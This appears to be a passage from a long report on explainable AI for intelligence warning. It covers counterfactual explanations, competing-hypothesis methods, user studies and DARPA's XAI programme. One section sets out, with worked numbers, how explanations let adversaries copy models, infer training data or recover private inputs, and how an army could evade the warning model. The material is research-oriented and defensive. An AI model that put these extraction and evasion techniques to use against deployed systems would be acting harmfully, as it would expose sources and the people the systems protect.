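MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature *k* typically lies from its median in the data. This distance favours explanations that change only one or two features.

Suppose a warning model estimates the probability that a neighbouring state will attack within a month. It uses three signs, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent:

log-odds = −3.2 + 1.5 × (leave cancelled) + 1.0 × (heavy rail traffic) + 2.0 × (field hospitals)

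probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

The model issues a warning at 50% or above.

| Signs present | Log-odds | Probability | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.3 | 79% | Yes |
| All except heavy rail traffic | 0.3 | 57% | Yes |
| All except cancelled leave | −0.2 | 45% | No |
| All except field hospitals | −0.7 | 33% | No |

When all three signs are present, restoring army leave would cancel the warning, and so would the absence of the field hospitals. Both explanations are faithful because each correctly describes what the model would do.

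### Competing, impossible and unstable changes

The analyst still has to decide which explanation to use. Each changes one sign, so counting changes produces a tie. The distance above can't break the tie if a sign is absent in most weeks, because the sign's median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides by zero. The agency must then choose another distance, and that choice may determine which explanation the analyst sees. Wachter and colleagues recommend showing several explanations. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that standard measures such as closeness often didn't match users' preferences. But the explanation an analyst prefers may be no more informative about an attack than the others.

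Neither explanation mentions rail traffic, although the model relies on it. Wachter and colleagues warn that such an omission does not prove that a feature was irrelevant.

Some counterfactuals describe impossible situations. If the software treats the three signs as ordinary numbers, the smallest change that brings the probability to exactly 50% is to reduce field hospitals from 1 to 0.35. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. The data coded race as 0 or 1, but the search produced values such as 0.3. When they allowed only 0 and 1, the search produced previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance brought the grades back into a normal range. It is harder to exclude impossible combinations of individually possible values. If field hospitals can only arrive by train, they are unlikely to appear without heavy rail traffic.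 The method treats features as independent, partly because accurate causal models are difficult to build.

Retraining can also change the explanation, even when the army has done nothing different. Suppose another month of data moves the model's constant from −3.2 to −2.9. The probability with all three signs rises only from 79% to 83%, but the probability without cancelled leave rises to 52%, so restoring leave no longer cancels the warning.

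The most serious problem is that a change that alters the model's output may not alter the adversary's intention. The model gives 33% when leave is cancelled, rail traffic is heavy and no field hospitals are visible, whether the hospitals never arrived or the army has just hidden them under trees. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes a belief that "need not reflect reality", and give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn.

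### How people read counterfactuals

People easily mistake an explanation of a model's prediction for a claim about what causes the outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*. In the first of two experiments, they asked 93 people how a friend called Tom could raise his salary. Some learned only that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000. Others also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. Those who read counterfactuals were more willing to recommend such changes, although they did not consider the features better predictors of salary than the other group did. In the second experiment, telling people that AI systems capture correlations, which may not be causal, weakened the effect. A diplomat who reads that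 the warning depends on field hospitals could make the same mistake and bargain for their removal while the plan of attack stays in place.

Judges made a different mistake in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), which showed them counterfactual explanations of defendants' risk scores. They generally understood the wording but mistook the hypothetical details for changes to the defendant's profile. A hurried analyst could similarly read "without field hospitals" as a report that the hospitals were gone.

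User tests have not consistently shown that counterfactual explanations improve decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) described earlier user tests as mixed and sometimes inconclusive. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that counterfactuals improved performance, especially among users who believed the model was less accurate. Those users may have examined the explanations more critically, which is a reason to show a warning model's past errors beside its explanations.

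Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with a model's help. People who saw counterfactuals with ranges of values that would change the prediction made better estimates than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals with single values produced no significant improvement, but the difference between the two types was not significant either. No type of explanation made people better at predicting the model's output for a new house.

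Ranges also led people to delegate more decisions to the model when they had full information about the house. This did little harm, because people generally made larger errors on their own. A model trained on a handful of past attacks may not justify the same confidence.

### Signs that separate an attack from an exercise

Analysts already have a method for choosing indicators called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed to make them consider alternatives. An analyst puts the hypotheses in the columns of a matrix and the evidence in the rows, marks how well each item fits each hypothesis, and discards evidence that fits all of them equally well. The analyst then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and lists future developments that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

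The warning model compares attacks with every other week in its training data, and most of those weeks were probably quiet. An analyst who sees troops moving is more likely to be choosing between an attack and a large exercise. Suppose the signs have these probabilities:

| Sign | Before an attack | Before an exercise | Odds of attack if present | Odds of attack if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave cancelled | 90% | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
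| Heavy rail traffic | 80% | 80% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Field hospitals | 70% | 10% | Multiplied by 7 | Divided by 3 |

If the army restores leave, the model's probability falls from 79% to 45%, but this doesn't help the analyst tell whether to expect an attack or an exercise, because only the field hospitals distinguish the two.

Even field hospitals do not settle whether an attack is coming. If the state holds 20 exercises for every attack, the prior odds of an attack are 1 to 20. Field hospitals raise them to 7 to 20, or a probability of 26%. ACH has no step for including prior odds. It also ignores the strength of supporting evidence, because it counts only negative ratings. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which a hypothesis rated 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 ranks below one rated 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1.

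Mandel and colleagues tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had just learned the method. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and the size of each tribe. The ACH group was better at judging which clues were useful, but its probability estimates were slightly less accurate and less consistent with one another. One reason may be that fewer analysts in the ACH group took account of the tribes' sizes. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work and found that only 3 of the 25 using ACH did so, compared with 13 of the other 25.

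Later experiments also gave the method little support. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university students and staff the same kind of evidence in different layouts. Putting hypotheses in columns, as ACH does, did not reduce reliance on confirming evidence alone, but putting them in rows did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts in a second study did not show this bias. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, told 159 people with training in assessing witnesses that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. ACH had no significant effect on their credibility ratings or choice of evidence.

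These results weaken the case for the procedure more than the case for looking for evidence that distinguishes between hypotheses, an idea that follows from probability theory. An agency can apply that idea to a model's counterfactuals without asking analysts to add up negative ratings.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller criticises counterfactuals for explaining why a model rejected an option without giving reasons why that option might be right. Learning that the warning depends on field hospitals does not tell an analyst how strong the case for an exercise is. He proposes instead a system that shows evidence for and against each hypothesis and need not recommend one. It is meant for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when people have time to explore, so it would often suit strategic warning but not a task like checking 1,090 launcher alarms.

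Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Towards the New XAI*. It gives each piece of evidence a weight, calculated like the field weights in record matching. If attack and exercise are the only possibilities, field hospitals multiply the odds of attack by 7, so their weight is the natural logarithm of 7, or about 1.9, in favour of attack. Cancelled leave has a weight of zero.

In the main experiment, 302 people classified houses as low, medium or high in price. The recommendation group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it, while the evidence group saw the evidence for all three classes and no recommendation. When the model was wrong, the recommendation group gave the model's answer 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the evidence group. The evidence group also disagreed more often when the model was right (24% against 18%), but its probability estimates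 were better overall. The approach failed when the evidence was misleading. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the evidence for one house favoured the wrong class, and everyone in the evidence group chose that class. An army could try to cause the same error in warning analysis by putting up empty hospital tents.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit among 375 people who estimated whether individuals earned more than the median income. The group that could open evidence for and against had the worst average score, although the differences between groups were not significant. Only 63% of that group opened evidence in every round. Differences between the two experiments may explain the conflict. The model was wrong on half of the houses that Le and colleagues chose, so relying on it less was especially helpful. Kornowicz's model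 was right in 15 of 20 cases, and its evidence stayed hidden until people asked for it.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while the kind of mistakes people make changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five designs tested. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes than people with no AI help. This shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation, and knowledge of the subject did not prevent it. People who explored evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as those working alone, but they took longest, at 48.5 seconds a decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

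If the same happened with a warning model, an analyst shown "attack likely" and a list of reasons would raise more false alarms and miss fewer attacks. Some governments might want that tradeoff, but they should choose it deliberately rather than end up with it because of how a screen was designed.

Tools for intelligence analysis are starting to include hypothesis comparison. In a scenario from *GroundWork* (2026), an analyst writes two competing five-year judgments and checks both against a document collection. The evaluation used such scenarios and expert feedback, which can show whether the tool seems useful but not whether it makes judgments more accurate.

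### Which counterfactuals an analyst can use

A counterfactual is a usable indicator if the analyst can defend it without referring to the model. The agency must be able to observe the change it describes in time to give warning, and the change must be possible given everything else the agency knows. It must also be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the others, and hard for an adversary to fake. The agency can also retrain the model several times and discard counterfactuals that appear in only some versions.

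The arrival of field hospitals could meet these conditions. In a week with cancelled leave and heavy rail traffic but no field hospitals, the model gives 33%, and the counterfactual is that hospitals would raise this to 79%. Analysts can ask for satellite images of likely sites and decide in advance what they would conclude from them, basing this on their own estimate of how often exercises include field hospitals, not on the model's 79%. The hospitals' disappearance is a weaker indicator because the army may have hidden them. Analysts would want confirmation, such as reports that the medical staff had returned to civilian hospitals.

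The search can only find changes to the model's inputs, which do not include events such as a signed ceasefire or a recalled ambassador. Analysts still have to think of such indicators themselves.

Restored leave fails as an indicator because it does not distinguish an attack from an exercise, and an army can restore leave with a single order. It is still useful for testing the model. CREST recommends letting analysts run "what-if" tests to see how sensitive a model is to each feature, but warns that people can invent a story for almost any combination of features. Here the test reveals a weakness that the agency should fix and that an adversary who saw the explanation could exploit.

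## Tests of what explanations reveal about secret sources and models

If an army learns that a warning depends on its field hospitals, it can hide them. Explaining a judgment about a person carries the same risk. Suppose software flags Karim Haddad as a suspect because of one intercepted call, and the agency tells him so without knowing whether he made the call. If he did, he can check which phone he used that night and throw it away, but if he is an innocent traveller, he needs the same fact to show that someone else made the call.

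An explanation can expose several kinds of secret:

| Secret | Explanation that could expose it | What a target could do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "The match rests on one call on Tuesday night" | Stop using that phone |
| Collection method | A heat map that marks a vehicle under a camouflage net | Conclude that the sensor sees through the net |
| Training data | A stored example showing a photograph from inside a base | Look for whoever took the photograph |
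| Model | The weight of each warning sign | Work out which preparations to hide |
| Threshold | "Five calls to this number would not have raised an alarm" | Make five calls |

*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy a model, find out what it was trained on or reconstruct private records. Most of the attackers could send a model their own cases and read the answers. A foreign army can rarely do that with an agency's detector, though it might buy the same commercial product or obtain reports the agency has shared.

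### Copying a model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … , so ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ* = *wᵢ*

Many heat maps are based on the model's gradient, which for a linear model is the complete list of its weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) uses this case to show that a single explanation can reveal a whole model.

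The warning model in the previous section is linear in its log-odds. Suppose the army sees a report that gives the probability of attack as 79%, with cancelled leave contributing 1.5, heavy rail traffic 1.0 and field hospitals 2.0. A probability of 79% corresponds to log-odds of 1.3, so the model's constant must be 1.3 − 4.5 = −3.2. The army can then calculate that if it cancels leave and fills the railways but hides the hospitals, the model's probability will be 33%, below the 50% needed for a warning. If the army could query the model directly, it could work out the same numbers without the explanation from four exact probabilities, one with no signs present and one for each sign alone.

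Explanations save attackers more effort when the model is harder to work out from its answers. Milli and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies on the networks' answers, with or without gradients. Copying the simplest network, which had 784 input pixels, took one gradient query or 784 ordinary ones. A copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks that classified photographs, gradients reduced the queries needed only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over noisy versions of each image, as some heat-map methods do, gave practically no protection.

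Counterfactuals help an attacker in a different way, because each one marks a point just across the model's decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, copied neural networks that predicted income, reoffending and credit default. The copies agreed with the originals on at least about 90% of test cases after 250 queries, and on 93% to 98% after 1,000. On the income data, an attack without counterfactuals reached only 81% agreement after 8,059 queries. Attackers who did not know what realistic cases looked like reached only about 85% agreement after 1,000 queries. Offering several varied counterfactuals per case, as Wachter and colleagues recommend for users, improved the copies.

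Interpretable models may be easier to copy exactly. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that reconstructed entire decision trees from counterfactuals. According to *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026), researchers have not established how many queries it would take to copy many other kinds of model completely.

An attack that uses explanations may not depend on them. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the components of an earlier attack that used LIME and SHAP to copy models of tabular data. They tested it on six datasets and five types of model. Choosing which features to vary by the explanations' rankings had no systematic advantage over choosing them at random. LIME also reports the range in which each value falls, and knowing the endpoints of these ranges raised the copy's agreement with the original model by up to 41 percentage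 points. But LIME's default ranges come from the quartiles of its background data, not from the model, so attackers with similar data could estimate them without the explanations.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack that requested no explanations. On models with continuous features, its copies agreed with the originals 7.0 points more often than copies made by the earlier attack, which used full explanations, so withholding the ranges had protected very little. But their attackers had suitable data, exact probabilities and the right type of model. An army has plenty of data about its own launchers, but it is much less likely to see the detector's probabilities.

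### Recovering records and inputs

An attacker may care more about a model's training data than about the model itself. Suppose an army suspects that someone leaked its photographs of a new launcher. If the army could confirm that an agency had trained a detector on those exact photographs, it would know it had a spy.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether explanations allow this kind of inference. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary away from the training examples, so small changes to those examples should affect the output less. The attack measures how much an explanation's credits vary across features:

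Var(*φ*) = Σ(*φᵢ* − mean of *φ*)²

If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. Half of the records were in the training data, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. The attacks were more accurate than guessing on shopping and hospital-stay records, which had hundreds or thousands of features, but did not work on two sets of photographs or on two datasets with few features. Models that memorise their training data are generally more vulnerable, which should worry an agency that trains a detector on a few dozen launchers.

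Explanations that show training examples reveal far more. When Shokri and colleagues attacked a method that justifies each output by citing influential training records, they recovered almost the whole training set for data with many features. Records of minorities were at particular risk because unusual cases influence a model more. A prototype network has a similar weakness but requires no attack, because it shows the analyst stored images, such as one of a launch tube.

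An explanation can also expose the case it explains, even if that case was never in the training data. With exact Shapley values and a linear model, a feature's credit is its weight times its distance from the average:

*φᵢ* = *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − average of *xᵢ*), so *xᵢ* = average of *xᵢ* + *φᵢ*/*wᵢ*

Suppose a model adds 0.2 points for every intercepted call to a certain number, and the average person has four such calls. If a leaked report shows that a suspect's calls added 1.0 point more than average, the agency must have intercepted 4 + 1.0/0.2 = 9 of them. A suspect who made 30 calls could then look for something that nine of them had in common.

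To estimate private data from a Shapley report, a reader needs to know the weight and the average. In an attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, researchers sent their own cases to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to learn how the data related to the reports, then used other people's Shapley reports to estimate those people's private data. Another team used heat maps to improve reconstructions of the underlying images. An agency that sends an ally a heat map but withholds the secret image may therefore still reveal part of what the image showed.

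### What defences cost in faithfulness

In *DeepLeak*, Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026) tested defences for 15 explanation methods on three image datasets. For methods with adjustable settings, they searched for settings that leaked less. For the others, they capped large attribution scores, set small ones to zero and added random noise. The defences reduced an attacker's ability to identify training images by 46.5% to 95%, depending on the method, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average.

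That small loss is weak evidence about faithfulness, because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by how little an explanation changed when the image changed slightly. A heat map that was identical for every image would score perfectly. They also tried a measure of fidelity but dropped it because its values were inconsistent across methods. Capping can make an explanation less faithful. In the earlier launcher example, the pad had a credit of 0.5 and the vehicle 0.3. With a cap of 0.3, the two look equally important, and the analyst can no longer see that the detector relied mainly on the pad.

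Shokri and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Their attacks did no better than guessing against SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They attribute this to the method's use of inputs unlike the real data, which can make explanations less faithful. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that better explanations can leak more. Oksuz and colleagues do not treat this as a general rule, because an explanation leaks only if it preserves the information an attack needs.

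Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set of results *S*,

P(result from *D* is in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(result from *D′* is in *S*)

If *ε* is 0.1, adding or removing one photograph can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. An explanation computed only from the finished model has the same guarantee. Oksuz and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not protect the case being explained or prevent the model from being copied, and that in practice it can substantially reduce both the model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations. The guarantee also applies to each photograph separately, so it would be much weaker for a spy who supplied 200 of them.

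### How American rules classify a model's output

ODNI's ICD 505 requires each agency's chief AI officer to decide whether a model could reasonably reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to. If it could, its output by default gets the highest classification and the most restrictive handling rules that apply to any of that data. Otherwise, staff classify the output as they would comparable material produced without AI.

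Suppose an agency trains its launcher detector on 10,000 commercial images and one top-secret photograph, and decides that the detector could reveal the photograph. An alarm on a new commercial image would then be top secret by default, even if it consisted only of a box and a score. The directive does not mention explanations separately, but a heat map from the detector presumably counts as output too. The agency could train a second detector without the secret photograph, but its explanations would not account for the first detector's alarms.

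Staff may depart from the default if established classification guidance warrants it. This exception matters because an older directive, ODNI's *ICD 710*, required agencies to use "the lowest appropriate classification" in all cases. An agency with clear guidance can follow both the default and *ICD 710*, but an analyst without such guidance has to mark a harmless alarm top secret.

Agencies may also withhold ICD 505's notice of AI use to protect sources, methods or security. A customer who does not know a model was involved has no reason to ask for an explanation of its output.

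### Layers, summaries and cleared examiners

Agencies already write reports for readers with different clearances. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) mentions alternate versions, sanitized text and portion marking, which gives each part of a report its own classification. An explanation of the Haddad match could have similar layers:

| Reader | What the reader sees | What the reader can check |
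|---|---|---|
| Analyst cleared for intercepts | The recording, phone, time and weight of each field | Whether Haddad is the speaker, and whether the match survives without the call |
| Customer with a lower clearance | "One intercept supports this match. Similar matches have been right 80% of the time." | Whether the evidence is strong enough for the planned action |
| Ally or the public | "Reporting links the two men" | Almost nothing |

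The middle layer is useful because it shows that everything depends on one source. A shorter explanation can leave out details and remain faithful, but not if the agency disguises the call with a cover story such as "several sources". That would be worse than no explanation, because the customer would trust the match for a false reason.

A tearline is a part of a report that an agency can release more widely. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the policy for writing them. According to the definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2012), a tearline gives the main content of a more secret report without exposing how the agency got the information. This works well for a conclusion such as "the brigade has left its barracks", but less well for an explanation, because explaining a judgment often means describing the source or method. A releasable summary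 of a match could still state how many independent sources support it, which fields disagree and whether it depends on any single item.

Another option is to let a cleared examiner see everything and report only conclusions. The examiner could rerun the match without the intercepted call and confirm that the customer's summary is accurate. The audits in ICD 505 come closest to this, but the directive guarantees access to the results only for the agency's own staff. An outside examiner would give an overseer a much stronger check, provided the examiner could run the model and not just read the agency's account of it. Haddad would gain less, because he might have lent the phone to a cousin, but the examiner could not ask him about it without revealing which phone it was. Closed court hearings have the same problem.

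Even an examiner's conclusions can reveal secrets. If Haddad has eight phones, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the one the agency heard, because 2³ = 8. An agency would need to limit the total number of answers about a case as well as review each one.

Publishing only error rates protects sources better than also giving reasons for individual cases. Customers and overseers can use the rates to compare a model with its alternatives and notice when it gets worse, but not to tell whether a particular match is wrong. Error rates can also help an adversary. If the agency published that the detector found 90% of launchers on pads and 10% of those under trees, any army would know where to hide its launchers. A single average would conceal the weakness from the army, but also from a customer who asks about launchers in a forest. The agency could publish only the average and give the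 separate figures to cleared customers and overseers.

### Testing a claim of secrecy

An agency that refuses to explain a match is making a prediction that the explanation would help an adversary. Oksuz and colleagues propose a measure that can test such predictions:

added leakage = attacker's success with the explanation − attacker's success without it

Everything else must stay the same, including the attacker's data, method and number of queries. The comparison by Magara and colleagues is a good example because it separated what the explanation revealed from what attackers could work out without it.

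A cleared examiner could run a similar test on the Haddad match. Suppose Haddad has five phones, and 40 officers who do not know the answer try to identify the one that the agency heard. Twenty of them see only what Haddad knows, and four identify the right phone. If the other 20 also read the proposed summary and five do so, the agency has little evidence that the summary is dangerous. If 18 do so once the summary includes the time of the call, the agency has a good reason to withhold the time, but not the rest.

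Such a test can refute a claim of secrecy more easily than it can prove that a release is safe. Ben Hmida and colleagues used a stronger attack and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had reported, so an explanation that passed the earlier tests could have failed theirs. A mistake also does far more harm when the source is a person rather than a phone, so an agency may reasonably demand more evidence before it releases anything about an informant.

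Facts that are harmless on their own can also identify a source when combined. ICD 505 accounts for this by directing officials to consider "classification by compilation". The officers in the test should therefore see everything the agency has already released about Haddad, along with the new summary.

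## DARPA's programme and other controlled experiments

Unless an explanation helps the people who read it, it doesn't matter how much of it an agency can safely release. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme to study whether explanations help, with experiments involving about 12,700 people. Researchers elsewhere have run many similar experiments, mostly with members of the public doing short tasks.

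### What DARPA set out to measure

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the programme's aim as helping users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trust is appropriate if people rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Gunning managed the programme, and his slides for it, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), list what a user should be able to find out, including when the system fails and how to correct an error.

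The programme had two problem areas, data analytics and autonomy. In data analytics, the example user was an intelligence analyst. Software searches large amounts of images, video and text and recommends items, and the analyst decides which to report as evidence and which to pursue. Gunning and Aha note that such software often raises false alarms and that its data change over time. In autonomy, an operator reviews how a drone or similar system behaved and decides which missions to give it next.

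Eleven teams built explainable systems, five for data analytics, three for autonomy and three for both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator. Together they proposed measuring whether users found an explanation clear and useful, whether they could predict what the system would do, whether they made better decisions with it, and whether they knew when to trust it.

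The plan called for four versions of each experiment: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and an ordinary black box. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanation. Comparing the new system with the black box shows whether explainability reduces accuracy, as DARPA expected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022) describes the goal as a range of methods that would let developers choose their own balance between explainability and accuracy.

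### DARPA's own verdict

At the end of the programme, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. The psychologists were supposed to build a computational model of explanation, but this was "a bridge too far", and they produced descriptive models instead. DARPA had also intended to test the teams on common problems, then decided it would learn more from a variety of problems. That gave the programme breadth, but the teams' results cannot be combined into a ranking of methods or a single estimate of how much explanations help.

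The programme found some evidence against the expected trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Training a system to explain itself gives it extra information to learn from, which sometimes made it more accurate. The retrospective also reports that no single solution works for everyone, because different users need different explanations. A team at Berkeley found that letting users give a system advice raised their trust more than explanations did, but this does not show whether the system deserved the extra trust.

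### Oregon State's three experiments

A team at Oregon State University tested explanations of AI systems that play strategy games. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the results changed the team's idea of what an explanation needs.

In the first experiment, 124 people without AI training watched an AI-controlled tank choose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanation, one saw heat maps of what the AI attended to, one saw bars showing the rewards the AI expected from each option, and one saw both. Participants tried to predict each of 14 choices, then described how the AI worked. Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The bars helped people predict choices more than the heat maps did. In every group, however, success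 varied widely between choices, and no group clearly improved with practice.

The team suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an AI that had no coherent plan, so it built an AI that plans ahead and displayed the future moves the AI had considered as a branching tree. Eleven students who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation. Another 11, who saw only the immediate options, made 20 such remarks. The study was small, and the counts do not show whether the remarks were correct.

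Participants were also spending effort working out how to use the explanations. The researchers therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. In this version, participants say what they think should happen over the next few rounds, watch what does happen, study the explanation, say why the AI acted as it did, and suggest changes. In another experiment, two groups used the same explanations to look for 10 known flaws in an AI's reasoning, but only one group followed the review. That group filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the other. It also found significantly more of the flaws, and a significantly larger share of its reports were correct.

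Since both groups had explanations, the improvement came from the routine. The experiment does not show whether the routine would have worked without explanations, or which of its steps mattered. An agency could use a similar review on a batch of launcher alarms now known to be true or false, to learn where the detector goes wrong. Reviewing each of 1,090 new alarms this way would take far too long.

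### Explanations against predictions alone

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, ran the comparison that matters most to an agency that already has an accurate model. They recruited 300 people online and gave each 50 cases. Half the people judged whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a defendant would reoffend. Within each half, a third had no AI help, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a short rule explaining it. The model was right about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

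When predicting income, people who saw the model's predictions were more accurate than people without help, but adding explanations made no further significant difference. When predicting reoffending, neither predictions nor explanations significantly improved accuracy. People followed the model more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but explanations did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the model, and ten of those 14 had seen predictions without explanations.

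Without the prediction-only group, the researchers would have credited the explanation with a benefit that came mostly from the prediction. Vendors make this mistake when they compare analysts who use a system with explanations to analysts who use no system. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one.

The form of the explanation may also matter. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to judge either incomes or professions, first alone and then with a model that was right on 62.5% of the cases. For half the cases, LIME showed how much each feature or word had counted towards the model's prediction. For the other half, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

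| Task | Accuracy alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The difference was clearest when the model was wrong about a case that the participant had first judged correctly. Participants kept their correct answer 24 times out of 38 when they saw similar cases, but only 13 times out of 31 when they saw feature weights. If the model had been wrong about both similar cases, participants had an obvious reason to doubt it.

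These results are promising but tentative. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Most participants had experience of machine learning, and none saw predictions without explanations. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, whose results favoured feature weights over examples. An imagery analyst could still benefit from seeing the two most similar earlier tiles with their objects identified, if the agency has confirmed those identifications.

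### Fraud analysts and their company's money

Professionals might use explanations better than the public does. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, tested this with three professional fraud analysts reviewing real orders from an online shop. The shop's model automatically approves the safest orders and rejects the riskiest. The analysts see the uncertain ones, which they can approve, decline or pass to a senior colleague.

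An earlier study with the same analysts had reported that explanations made them more accurate. But its designers had raised the share of fraudulent orders to 50% and counted all errors equally. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the true share, 15%, and measured the money that wrong decisions cost. With the values they chose, the measure works out as:

regret = (0.8 × value of genuine orders declined + 3 × value of fraudulent orders approved) / (4 × value of all genuine orders)

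Declining a genuine $100 order thus costs $80, because the customer may go elsewhere, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The analysts judged 500 orders under each of seven conditions. The times below include ten minutes for every order they passed to a colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and the model's score | 8.9% | 51 |
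| Score explained by TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 |
| Score explained by TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Score explained by LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
| Score with randomly chosen features as the "explanation" | 9.0% | 56 |
| Score with irrelevant features, such as the seconds on the clock | 9.7% | 62 |

The score made the analysts much faster. None of the explanations significantly reduced regret compared with the score alone, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. Random features did about as well as real explanations. Yet the analysts said they were certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, although they passed on about as many orders as before.

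With only three analysts, one person's habits could have affected every figure. The conditions also ran mostly in sequence, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random ones. Still, the conflict with the earlier study suggests that an agency could test a launcher detector's explanations on a set in which half the tiles contain launchers and get a result that disappears when nearly all the tiles are empty.

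### Pooled results

Meta-analyses combine many experiments on a common scale. The usual one here is Hedges' *g*, which, apart from a small correction for sample size, is

*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores

If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of about 2 points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) addresses explanations most directly, covering 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI with explanations did better than people without help, but only slightly better than people who had AI without explanations. The latter comparison covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation (attribution, counterfactual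 or examples) made no significant difference. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) also found a positive effect overall, but from only nine articles.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published two broader analyses of whether people and AI do better together than apart. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data.

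| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
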